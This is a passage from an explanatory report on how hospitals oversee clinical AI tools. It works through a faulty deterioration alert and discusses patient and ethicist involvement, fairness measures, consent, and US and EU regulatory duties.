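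On Friday night a nurse sees a patient with cold hands and a high lactate result but a low score from the AI tool. The nurse calls the rapid-response team anyway, and the patient recovers. The nurse files a near-miss report with the AI flag ticked. The hospital then works through the following steps.

| Step | Action in this case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Treat the report as urgent, because other patients may be at risk | Clinical reviewer from the stewardship group |
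| Containment | Keep the alert on, warn the wards and start manual scores | Tool owner or named deputy |
| Search for the cause | Save the data, then trace the missing results | Head of patient safety |
| Choice of remedy | Repair the connection to the laboratory field | Stewardship group, through its chair |
| Notice | Tell the manufacturer at once, and patients after a review of their records | Tool owner for the manufacturer; head of patient safety for patients |
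| Restart | Return to normal use after tests | Stewardship group, through its chair |

#### Triage and containment

On Saturday morning, the reviewer asks the technology owner how many alerts there have been since the update. The answer is 21 in four days, against an expected 37. That is about 2.6 standard errors below normal, and the limit in the monitoring plan is three. But that limit is meant to prevent false alarms when nobody has another reason for concern, and here a nurse has raised one. Waiting for the weekly count would be risky, because if alerts average 39 a week, the count would fall below its limit of 41 only about 60% of the time.

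Switching the alert off, which may be the deputy's first instinct, would be a mistake in this case. The alert is missing patients, but most of the pages it still sends are as useful as before. Suppose the hospital found before launch that manual observation scores catch 50 of the 100 patients, and that the rapid-response team prevents half of the events it is warned about.

| Option | Patients caught, out of 100 a month | Events prevented |
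|---|---|---|
| Alert working normally, for comparison | 70 | 35 |
| Leave the faulty alert as it is | 45 | 22 or 23 |
| Switch it off and use manual scores | 50 | 25 |
| Keep it on and add manual scores | 65 | 32 or 33 |

The deputy therefore leaves the alert on, tells every ward that a low score should not reassure them, and starts manual scoring. If the wards hold 240 patients and a nurse spends two minutes on each score every four hours, the hospital needs 48 extra hours of nursing a day. It can manage that for a weekend, but probably not for a month.

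If the update had instead produced hundreds of false pages, the deputy should have paused the alert, because each page takes a nurse away from another patient. But pausing a tool that works also does harm. In a normal month, going back to manual scores alone would mean ten more deteriorations, and possibly more if nurses were out of practice at manual scoring.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the people who oversee a radiology tool authority similar to the deputy's power to act alone. They can narrow the tool's use, suspend it, or require an update or retraining.

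#### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

Before anyone attempts a repair, the technology owner saves the scores, the inputs and the version numbers of both the alert and the record system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls the aim of such records "reconstructability", meaning an investigator can later work out what the tool received and produced. The technology owner then enters the Friday patient's lactate result by hand in a test copy, and the score rises above the threshold. Comparing the inputs shows that no lactate result has reached the alert since Tuesday.

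The head of patient safety also needs to know why nobody caught the fault sooner. The daily check detected missing scores but not missing inputs. The team that updated the record system didn't know that the alert used the field, because the inventory listed only "laboratory results". It should have named each field.

The stewardship group's main choices are to restrict, repair, replace or withdraw the alert. It could restrict the alert if the fault affected only some wards or patients. Repair makes sense here because the cause is known and the correction is small. The group would look for a replacement if the manufacturer couldn't correct a serious fault but the hospital still needed an alert. Withdrawal would be right if the alert caught few patients whom the manual scores missed, or if the hospital could no longer monitor it.

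#### Telling the manufacturer and the patients

The tool owner should tell the manufacturer on Saturday, before the investigation is complete, because other hospitals with the same record system may have the same fault. The record-system vendor also needs to know, because its update set off the failure. Sittig has said that health care providers, AI developers and record-system vendors should share responsibility for safe AI, as Medical Dialogues reports. Some faults lead to a recall. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The law may also require the hospital to report the event to a regulator.

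The technology owner reruns the tool on the stored data with the lactate results restored and finds 16 patients who should have triggered an alert but didn't. A clinician who had no part in their care reads their records and finds that four deteriorated, and that an earlier visit from the rapid-response team might have helped two of them. The senior doctor should speak to all four patients or their families, because the clinician could be wrong that an earlier visit would have made no difference to the other two. The case for telling the remaining 12 is less clear, since they came to no harm and the news might alarm them.

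#### Tests before restart

Because this is a software repair, the technology owner can check it by loading 1,000 past admissions into a test copy of the updated record system and running the alert on them. Every score should match the one the alert produced before the update, and any difference needs an explanation. This is a much stricter test than a short trial on the wards, where the hospital expects only about 19 alerts in two days and chance alone could easily change that number by four or five. After the scores have been compared, the data scientist checks for a day or two that live lactate results are arriving.

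The stewardship group has more options than yes or no. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes AEGIS, a framework that researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden developed for changes to medical AI. Under AEGIS, a new version can be approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review or rejected, and a separate alarm covers the version already in use. For the deterioration alert, conditional approval could mean that the wards keep using the manual scores for the first few days after the repair.

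The hospital should also change the conditions that let the fault through. The technology owner adds a daily check on every input, and the record-system team agrees to test the alert before each update. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, one sign that a feedback loop works is that reviewers' findings lead to changes in thresholds or in how the AI responds. The safety office should tell the nurse what the report changed, because staff who never hear back have little reason to file another.

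## What patients and ethicists contribute

Before the hospital repaired the deterioration alert, the fault caused it to miss 16 patients, 12 of whom came to no harm. Some of those 12 would probably want to know what happened, and others would rather not. The hospital can't determine from its logs whether it should tell them. Patients can tell the stewardship group what they would want to know, and an ethicist can help the group decide what the hospital owes to people whose wishes differ.

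### Why patients should have a say

Patients bear the harm when a tool fails. If a doctor sets the alarm threshold too high, a patient may have a cardiac arrest, while the doctor faces only poor monthly figures. People who bear a risk should have a say in how large it may be, even if they have no expertise. Including patients also counterbalances the interests of the tool's owner, who wants the alert to succeed, and of ward staff, who want fewer pages.

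Patients also know things about care that staff don't, such as what it is like to be woken at 3 a.m. for a check that finds nothing, or whether they felt free to say no when a doctor asked to record the consultation. Staff could ask about these things, but they would have to think of the questions first.

These arguments support including different people. Anyone who might end up on the ward has a stake in the alert, but useful knowledge comes from people who have been through the relevant care. A man who has lived with heart failure for ten years may know nothing about the maternity ward. One standing patient member is therefore a sensible minimum, and the hospital should invite others when a tool affects patients whose experience that member doesn't share.

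Most guidance on involving patients concerns the design of a tool. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* distinguishes patients who inform a system's design from patients who help oversee a system in use, and finds that researchers have paid much less attention to patients' role in oversight.

### What patients want from oversight

Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, asked 42 US patients what they would need to know before trusting AI in heart care. The team, from the Mayo Clinic and Yale, ran three written online discussions in October and November 2022. Each lasted two days, so participants could read one another's answers and think before replying. They discussed four invented cases: a smartwatch that reads heart rhythm, a stethoscope that classifies murmurs, a monitor for patients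 who have had a heart attack, and a tool that estimates the risk of sepsis after surgery.

Participants wanted several layers of oversight. Some looked to the FDA to provide it, and many wanted their own care team to review the AI's output before anyone acted on it. One imagined "a board with medical providers and patient representatives setting rules" and checking that people followed them. Participants also wanted to know who could see, share or sell their data. Their trust in oversight depended more on confidence in the people responsible for the AI than on facts about the AI itself.

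In the accompanying survey, 28 of the 42 thought it important to be told about every use of AI in their care, and 28 thought it important to help decide whether to use it. In the written comments, several people didn't mind whether anyone told them about AI in appointment scheduling. Views on consent ranged from wanting to be asked every time to one participant who "could not care less".

The researchers deliberately invited more people from groups that US medical research has underrepresented, and 15 participants were Black. But all 42 participants came from a register of research volunteers, 34 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 26 said they were familiar with AI. Opinions may also have changed since ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022.

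For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine hospitals in a New Jersey network, and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, members gave an average of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33 to the statement that patients should be able to opt out, and 1.38 to letting AI decide treatment alone. This group was even less typical of patients in general, since 20 of the 21 were White and 17 had a degree.

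In both studies, patients placed much of their trust in a clinician who checks the AI's output. Automation bias makes that check weaker than patients may assume, so a hospital should read these answers as a demand for an effective check, not as support for relying on the doctor. Patients might answer differently if they knew how little time doctors have to do the checking.

### Forms of involvement

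Hospitals can involve patients in at least four ways, which differ most in what patients can decide.

| Form | What patients can decide | Preparation and pay | How it becomes token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seat on the stewardship group | Whether to approve, return, restart or withdraw a tool, with one vote among several | Training in the basic measures, all the papers, a briefing before meetings; pay for reading time too | Staff settle the matter beforehand, or always outvote the patient |
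| Advisory panel | Nothing directly, but members can say what they would accept across many tools | A short course and plain explanations of each tool; pay for each session | Staff choose what the panel sees and never reply to it |
| Community review of one tool | Conditions for its use, if the hospital agrees beforehand to accept them | A day or two on that tool; pay, travel, childcare and interpreters | The review begins after the hospital has signed the contract |
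| Complaint route | Nothing, but a patient can make the hospital examine a case | Notice that the tool exists and a named contact; no pay | Staff answer each complaint separately and never look for a pattern |

A patient with a voting seat has to prepare for meetings as well as attend them. Suppose the patient attends twelve two-hour meetings a year and reads for four hours before each. That is 72 hours of work, or $2,880 at $40 an hour. The other members do this work on a salary, so an unpaid seat will tend to go to someone who is retired or well off. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, which concerns health chatbots, warns that researchers and technologists usually hold more power than patients, unless the patients have considerable privilege themselves.

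Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes Stanford Health Care's advisory panel of 14 patients. Members receive training in the fundamentals of AI and meet in monthly focus groups to help with ethical assessments of AI tools. Michelle Mello, a law professor, reports that patients can take part meaningfully and that they improve the process, though she helped develop the programme she is judging.

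The Mayo Clinic has a similar board of patients and community members, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers, clinicians and administrators can present projects to it, and the board has written its own framework for evaluating them. If presenting is voluntary, the projects that most need a patient's view may never reach the board. A hospital could avoid this by sending its panel every high-risk tool and letting members choose others from the inventory.

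Community review suits a tool that raises an unusual question for a particular group. For example, a hospital could bring together people with cancer and bereaved relatives for two days before using an algorithm that prompts oncologists to discuss end-of-life wishes. They might accept the prompt on condition that doctors mention a computer's estimate of survival only if the patient asks, which standing committee members are unlikely to know enough to propose.

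A complaint route reaches far more patients than any panel, but only if they know a tool exists. One participant in the cardiovascular study wanted to be told about AI mainly to know whom to contact if something went wrong. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* recommends feedback channels and advisory boards with diverse members. Having both helps because a panel can look for patterns in complaints that staff answered one by one.

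*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* argues that patients' input has consequences only if some body in the organisation can receive, process and act on it. All these forms can fail without such a body. A 300-bed hospital would probably do best to start with one voting seat for a patient and a complaint route. The patient member could then put complaints on the agenda, and the existing patient council could serve as the panel.

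### Committees that have patient members

Few studies have counted how often patients take part in overseeing AI. Idnay, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, surveyed leaders of 36 US medical research institutions about their decisions on generative AI. Senior leaders took part in those decisions at 34 institutions. Patients and community representatives took part significantly less often, and took no part at institutions without a formal AI committee. This suggests that a committee helps patients take part, although institutions that set up committees early may be those that already listen to patients. All 36 belong to a federally funded research network, and 15 answered only for their research centre, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary hospitals.

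In *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, Pomey, Ka and colleagues (2026) studied two patients who joined the steering committee of a Montréal teaching hospital in 2024. The committee doesn't specialise in AI. Fourteen people applied, and the chief executive and the quality director interviewed three of them. The researchers then interviewed the two patients, 16 directors, the complaints commissioner and the former chief executive.

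All the directors said the patients' presence hadn't stopped anyone speaking freely. Fourteen interviewees said the patients' questions about jargon helped the whole committee, since directors who hadn't understood something no longer had to admit it. During budget cuts, one patient asked whether anyone was assessing the effect on patients, and the hospital began grading its savings measures by the risk to patients. One also asked why the hospital didn't have more AI projects, so patient members may push for more AI as well as slow things down.

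The difficulties were mostly practical. Nobody had clearly defined the patients' role, and one director admitted making up the objectives. Both patients had signed confidentiality agreements but still couldn't see some documents, and somebody left them off a mailing list. "If there is no trust, why are we here?" one of them asked. The hospital has since improved access to documents, introduced three-year terms and arranged for patient members to coach one another.

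These results are based only on what people said, because the researchers didn't get permission to attend meetings or read the committee's documents. Five of the nine authors had helped to introduce the patient members. The hospital chose patient members with experience of strategic work, which made it easier for them to speak up but also made them more like the directors.

### Whether patients can judge technical evidence

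Patient members often can't tell a good validation study from a bad one, but neither can most doctors on the group, which is why it has a data scientist. Many of the group's decisions also depend on values once somebody has explained the figures. The data scientist can establish how many more events a lower threshold would catch, but a patient can judge as well as a statistician whether catching them justifies waking many more people who were going to be fine.

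A patient's value judgement can rest on a misunderstood fact. For instance, a patient member might think a fall in positive predictive value means the AI is failing, when successful treatment caused the fall. The data scientist therefore has to explain what the figure leaves out, preferably using counts of people instead of rates. Staff who are new to AI need the same explanation. In *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, Batchelder and Dale (2026) found that such staff at a small Vermont hospital often asked basic questions that were as useful as the enthusiasts' contributions.

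Representation is a more serious problem than understanding. Patients disagree, and a single member brings only one set of values. If two-thirds of patients want to know about every use of AI, a member chosen at random will hold the minority view one time in three. In a random panel of 14, people with that view would form a majority only about 6% of the time. Real panels aren't random, and both studies of patients' preferences attracted unusually educated people, so a hospital should occasionally survey ordinary patients on questions that divide opinion.

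### What a tool should predict

Ethicists can help with decisions that come before any measurement, starting with what a tool should predict. Ziad Obermeyer, who helped to propose algorithmic stewardship in 2020, studied a well-known example with colleagues in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). A large US hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a care-management programme, which gives extra help to people with complex needs. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients.

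The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Without this gap, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

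The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a monthly report comparing predicted with actual cost would not have revealed the problem. Somebody had to ask what the programme was for, because cost was a defensible target for saving money but a poor one for helping the sickest people. The researchers later worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Even a count of illnesses has a weakness, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses.

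The deterioration alert could have the same fault. It counts an unplanned transfer to intensive care as an event, so its scores reflect doctors' decisions about whom to transfer as well as which patients deteriorate. If doctors transfer older patients less readily, the alert will score those patients too low for their condition. An ethicist can raise this before the silent run, while the definition of an event is still easy to change.

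In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) call for a close logical link between what a tool computes and the purpose it serves. They add that experts may not agree on how to define some outcomes, such as long-term benefit. An ethicist can't resolve this disagreement, but can make the group write down which definition it chose and who might be worse off as a result.

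### Which errors matter more

Choosing a threshold means judging how bad one kind of error is compared with another. With the lower threshold for the deterioration alert, the hospital catches ten more events a month but has 210 more false alarms. A group choosing between the two thresholds is therefore judging whether one missed event is at least 21 times as bad as one needless page. Few groups state the ratio they are using, and an ethicist can ask them to.

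Developers make the same choice when they decide what counts as success. McCradden and colleagues describe the trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease. Its developers set targets of more than 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software clears). A tool that only just met the first target would miss nearly a quarter of cases. That target may be reasonable, since eye specialists in earlier studies had found between 33% and 73% of cases, but it is less reassuring for a patient who would otherwise have seen a specialist and now goes home after a clear result.

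The right balance depends on what staff do with the output. A false alarm from the deterioration alert leads to an unneeded visit from a nurse and perhaps some lost sleep. Stein and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within three months, whose predictions doctors might misread as a sign that treatment is futile. A false alarm from that model could lead doctors to withhold a treatment that would have worked.

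### Two fairness measures that conflict

A hospital can define equal performance between groups in several ways, and meeting one definition can make it impossible to meet another. Suppose a simple version of the alert gives every patient one of two scores. A high score means a 22% risk of deterioration and triggers a page, and a low score means a 2% risk. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, but deterioration is more common in group A.

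| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 70 | 40 |
| Patients with a high score | 250 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who deteriorate | 55 (22%) | 22 (22%) |
| Patients with a low score | 750 | 900 |
| Of these, patients who deteriorate | 15 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Sensitivity | 55 of 70 (79%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| False alarms among patients who stay well | 195 of 930 (21%) | 78 of 960 (8%) |

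Calibration is perfect in both groups, because each score means the same risk for everybody, but the error rates differ widely. A patient in group B who deteriorates has a 45% chance of getting no warning, compared with 21% in group A.

The hospital could raise sensitivity in group B to 79% by paging nurses about some of its low-score patients too. It would need about 470 extra pages to catch nine more events. Only 5.5% of pages about group B would then be correct, compared with 22% for group A, and nurses would soon learn to take them less seriously. A tool with finer scores could do this with fewer extra pages, but it couldn't remove the conflict. For any group,

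false-alarm rate = (patients who deteriorate ÷ patients who stay well) × (false alarms ÷ correct alarms) × sensitivity.

If a page is equally likely to be correct in both groups and sensitivity is also equal, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor still differs, so the false-alarm rates must differ. The conflict disappears only if deterioration is equally common in both groups or the tool makes no mistakes.

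The Mayo Clinic paper calls every numerical definition of fairness "deeply limited" and treats the absence of measured bias as necessary but not sufficient for a tool to be acceptable. Almost no tool could achieve equality on every measure, so this condition can't require it. The group has to choose its measure before it sees the results, within the limits of non-discrimination law.

For the deterioration alert, equal sensitivity seems more important, because a page brings help and a missed event can kill. For a tool whose output might lead doctors to withhold treatment, the false-alarm rate matters more. The ethicist should also ask why deterioration is less common in group B. If staff record a smaller share of that group's events, the score only appears calibrated in the table, and adjusting the threshold would not fix the under-recording.

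### When to tell patients and when to ask them

When North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, was considering an AI scribe, its doctors asked whether patients had to consent first. The small, rural hospital, about 45 minutes by road from the next one, took the question to its ethics committee in early 2025. Staff already obtained consent for a human scribe, but it was unclear whether that consent covered software that kept recordings on the vendor's servers.

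The ethics committee advised telling patients about the AI scribe and getting their spoken or written consent. It also recommended forming a group to set AI policy. The AI committee formed as a result decided what level of consent was appropriate and made sure that patients could opt out where necessary. Its members come from clinical care, IT, informatics, operations, compliance and medical ethics, and Batchelder and Dale mention no patients among them. Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article. The article does not report how many patients declined or whether they felt free to do so.

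Stein and colleagues offer a scheme for deciding such cases, with three levels:

- Disclosure is a general written notice, for low-risk tools. The patient doesn't have to do anything.
- Assent means telling the patient about the tool and using it only if the patient agrees.
- Informed consent adds a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. It applies to high-risk tools, and to medium-risk tools if refusing one would put the patient at greater risk.

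They put AI scribes at the level of assent because recordings can leak and errors can stay in the record, but a patient who declines loses little when the doctor writes the note instead. This agrees with the advice in Vermont. The time needed is also manageable, since asking a 20-second question at 10,000 consultations a month takes about 56 hours, whereas a five-minute discussion at each would take more than 800.

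The scheme is harder to apply to the deterioration alert. A missed event can be fatal, and refusing the alert might increase a patient's risk. Both are reasons to seek informed consent. But the alert only prompts a nurse to go to the bedside, and a nurse needs no special permission to check on a patient. A notice on admission, with a contact for questions, seems enough.

Stein and colleagues also conclude that a doctor who overrules an AI tool needn't tell the patient. The evidence from patients doesn't fully support this. In the cardiovascular study, 31 of 42 participants thought it important for doctors to explain how they had used an AI result, and some would seek a second opinion after a disagreement. Reporting every dismissed alert would make little sense when three-quarters of them are false. But a patient who deteriorates after a doctor has dismissed a correct alert has a much stronger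 claim to be told.

The 12 patients whom the fault did not harm could receive a short letter explaining that a monitoring tool had failed for four days, that a review had found no harm to them, and that a named person would answer questions. They could then choose whether to ask for more detail.

### Advice without power

Critics say that hospitals use ethicists for "ethics washing", announcing principles without acting on them. *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* uses the phrase "ethical theater" for evaluations that ignore how a health system works. The number of ethicists involved can't disprove this criticism. In the survey by Idnay and colleagues, 13 of the 36 institutions involved an ethicist in decisions on generative AI and another 10 involved an ethics committee. Seven involved neither, and six leaders weren't sure. Where a leader doesn't know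 whether an ethicist takes part, any ethicist involved has probably blocked few projects.

North Country is a partial answer, since advice from a committee without a vote led to a consent policy and a new governing body. However, the advice didn't block anything the hospital wanted. The hospital could still use its scribe, and the AI committee's listed options are approval, conditional approval and deferral, but not outright refusal. An ethicist's influence is clearer when following the advice costs money or delays a tool that executives have already announced.

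The Mayo Clinic's Biomedical Ethics and AI Advisory Council has somewhat more authority. It creates institutional policy as well as advising leaders, and its members consult on individual cases. *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* goes much further and proposes standing ethics councils with seats reserved for the people most affected. These councils could decide how success is measured, define unacceptable risk, and pause or retire tools.

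Letting the ethicist delay a proposal seems more defensible than letting the ethicist alone veto it. A veto would be hard to justify because refusing a useful tool also harms patients, and the ethicist has no better claim than patients do to decide which risk is worse. The ethicist could return any proposal once, with written reasons, and the stewardship group would have to answer in writing before approving it. If the group approved the proposal anyway, both documents would go to the hospital's board.

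The hospital would also need to record the ethicist's objections and how it responded to them. If an ethicist reviews 40 proposals in a year and the hospital approves all 40, the approvals alone don't show whether the hospital followed the ethicist's advice or the ethicist gave none. If the record shows that the ethicist objected to ten proposals, and that the hospital changed six, dropped one and overruled the objection to three, the board and the patient member can examine those decisions, starting with how the three tools approved over objections performed afterwards.

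## What regulators and accreditors require

The hospital appoints everyone on its stewardship group, including the patient member and the ethicist. If an official from a regulator joined, they would be the only member the hospital hadn't appointed. The official could warn the group early that a plan would break a rule, and would learn how AI tools perform on wards, which people who write rules seldom see.

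But if a tool the group approved harmed somebody, the regulator would have to investigate a decision its own official had helped make. Taking away the official's vote solves only part of the problem, because someone who has met the same colleagues every month for two years may still be slow to report them.

The patient member's seat takes about 72 hours a year, including reading. If a regulator filled a similar seat in 5,000 hospitals, which is fewer than the United States has, it would need 360,000 hours a year, or about 200 full-time staff. An agency could pay for that, but the same hours would allow each hospital a yearly visit of four and a half days by two inspectors, who could look at the wards and the logs as well as the papers prepared for a meeting.

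A regulator is therefore more useful outside the group, where it can set rules, inspect, and combine reports from many hospitals. Sending an observer to a few hospitals would still make sense while an agency is drafting new rules.

### The argument for local oversight

An outside regulator has to choose which tools to approve itself and which to leave to hospitals. Panch and colleagues would leave most of them to hospitals, for four reasons:

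1. A new algorithm is much easier to make than a new drug or physical device, so regulators will receive more of them than they can review.
2. Algorithms should change when the underlying data change, and every change adds to the regulator's work.
3. Many algorithms can't identify causes, and their inner workings are hard to inspect, so nobody can always predict when one will fail.
4. The effect on patients depends on local staff, patients and routines, which a regulator can't see when it reviews a product in isolation.

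Panch and colleagues regard clinical AI as "encoded clinical knowledge", closer to what a doctor knows than to a drug. Regulators don't approve medical practice the way they approve drugs, and clinicians will decide which patients a tool suits. Panch and colleagues would keep central approval for tools that work without clinician review, could do serious harm, or are designed to serve a whole country, such as those in a national screening programme. They point to financial audit as a field where decentralised checking already works within explicit common standards.

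The fourth reason is the best supported. Epic's sepsis score needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so a single threshold set at national approval could not have worked for all of them. The third is weaker because hospitals can't see inside a model either. It supports monitoring tools in use, whoever does it. The comparison with a doctor's knowledge also fails because a doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients, while a company can sell a model with the same mistake to 700 hospitals.

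#### The forecast for 2025

To test their first reason, Panch and colleagues extended the FDA's yearly counts of AI devices for 2014 to 2020 in a straight line, which gave 185 in 2025 and 274 in 2030. They expected both figures to be too low.

The forecast was too low. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study that counted 331 authorisations in 2025, which is 79% above the forecast for that year and already more than the forecast for 2030. IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Medical Device List* (2025), a vendor's page, gives 295. The FDA's own list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, shows about 200 decisions between March and September 2025. The forecast was already out of date in 2024, for which FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 253 authorisations.

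The growth supports the prediction about volume, but it doesn't show that a central regulator can't cope, since the FDA authorised those 331 devices. It may have managed partly because 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised since 1995 took the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The counts don't show whether reviewers had enough time for each device. They also exclude tools outside the FDA's remit, for which hospitals have no central review to rely on.

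#### The five prerequisites in 2026

Panch and colleagues said in 2022 that their scheme needed five things first. None of them fully exists in 2026.

- **A medical specialty of clinical AI.** Some hospitals have a chief AI officer or named tool owners, but these are posts within a hospital and not an established specialty.
- **A framework for accountability.** Panch and colleagues thought local stewardship couldn't be effective until courts or legislators settled who is liable. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a *JAMA* Viewpoint published online in December 2025, still find it unclear who must pay when things go wrong in the United States.
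- **Open data.** Independent researchers need the development data to reproduce a tool's results, and each hospital needs a local test set. Large public datasets cover only a few areas of medicine.
- **Registries of exposed patients.** Hospitals usually know who received a drug, but not who has had a "dose of AI". An inventory lists the tools in a hospital, and the FDA's list covers devices on the market. Neither identifies patients.
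- **Public engagement.** Stanford's panel of 14 patients and the Mayo Clinic's board are good examples, but few hospitals have anything similar.

Even with all five in place, hospitals would differ greatly in what they could do. According to Palmieri and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Health systems told Parker and colleagues that AI governance can't keep relying on volunteers, and that they feared they wouldn't have the money to hire or train staff. Panch and colleagues concede that their scheme moves the burden of regulation without reducing it. It could even increase the total. If each of the 731 hospitals that were using the second version of Epic's sepsis score tested it for 100 hours, that one product would take 73,100 hours of testing.

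Hospitals would also be judging themselves. The scheme's oversight body is independent of the clinical AI department, but it still belongs to a hospital that has paid for the tool. Local oversight needs an outside reviewer, like the outside auditor who checks a company's accounts.

### What the FDA covers

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the FDA's control. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from 29 January 2026. It explains the four conditions that software must meet to qualify:

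- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals, or patterns such as a run of repeated measurements.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

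The deterioration alert in the 300-bed hospital fails this test. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts a professional to signs of deterioration, as well as an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The agency reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis of an alert, and that urgency makes automation bias worse.

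The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still counts this software as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover a score that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the score predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also covers a tool that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for review, unless the tool also analyses the scan.

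The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. That seems right, at least for hospital alerts. The agency first issued the revision on 6 January without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. It issued a version with a minor correction on 29 January.

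Guidance isn't binding. Palmieri and colleagues describe the FDA as concentrating its enforcement on automated tools with no physician involved, though its formal remit is much wider and includes tools like the deterioration alert, where a nurse reads every page. A tool can count as a device without having clearance, so the technology owner should ask the manufacturer for the FDA submission number and look it up. A tool missing from the FDA's list of AI devices may still have clearance, because the agency compiles the list mainly by searching for AI terms in public summaries.

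#### Monitoring and planned changes

The FDA's rules on monitoring apply mostly to manufacturers, who must investigate complaints and report serious problems. Hospitals must report some injuries, but the agency's decision-support guidance does not require them to measure a tool's sensitivity or check for drift. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said in 2024 that health systems needed to "step up" their governance of AI or be left "holding the bag on liability".

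Manufacturers once had to file a new application whenever they altered the data, the algorithm or the intended use. They can now get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they carry. This answers part of the second argument for local oversight, because the FDA doesn't have to review each change separately. But hospitals may also receive a new version without a new FDA decision, so they should ask to see the plan before they buy the tool.

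In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. The request created no duties, and the decision-support guidance that followed in January 2026 doesn't require monitoring. For now, a US hospital that wants to know whether its alert's performance has drifted has to arrange the measurement itself.

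#### Discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the rule that the federal health department finalised in May 2024, a hospital must make a "reasonable effort" to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from the decision tools it uses in patient care. Parker and colleagues note that investigators will check whether the hospital has a way to review its tools and whether staff use them as intended.

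A hospital has a duty to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and it needs an inventory to do so. The deterioration alert uses age, so it qualifies. The rule also covers tools that aren't automated, so an old formula on a laminated card can fall under it.

State officials can also ask hospitals which decision tools they use. In 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began writing to hospital chief executives to ask for a list of all the commercial decision tools they used, the purpose of each, and a contact for the people who checked it for unequal effects. Several of a stewardship group's tasks would have made that letter easy to answer.

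### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the hospital itself, which it calls a deployer. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
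- monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- cooperate with the authorities.

A public hospital must also register its use of certain high-risk systems. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act because it is, or is part of, a product that needs outside assessment under other EU law, as most AI medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for emergency patient triage. *The EU AI Act* includes an assessment of effects on fundamental rights among the duties for high-risk systems in general, but Article 27 of the Act itself requires one only for certain Annex III uses. A public hospital would need one for software that triages emergency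 patients, but probably not for a scan reader that is high-risk only because of device law.

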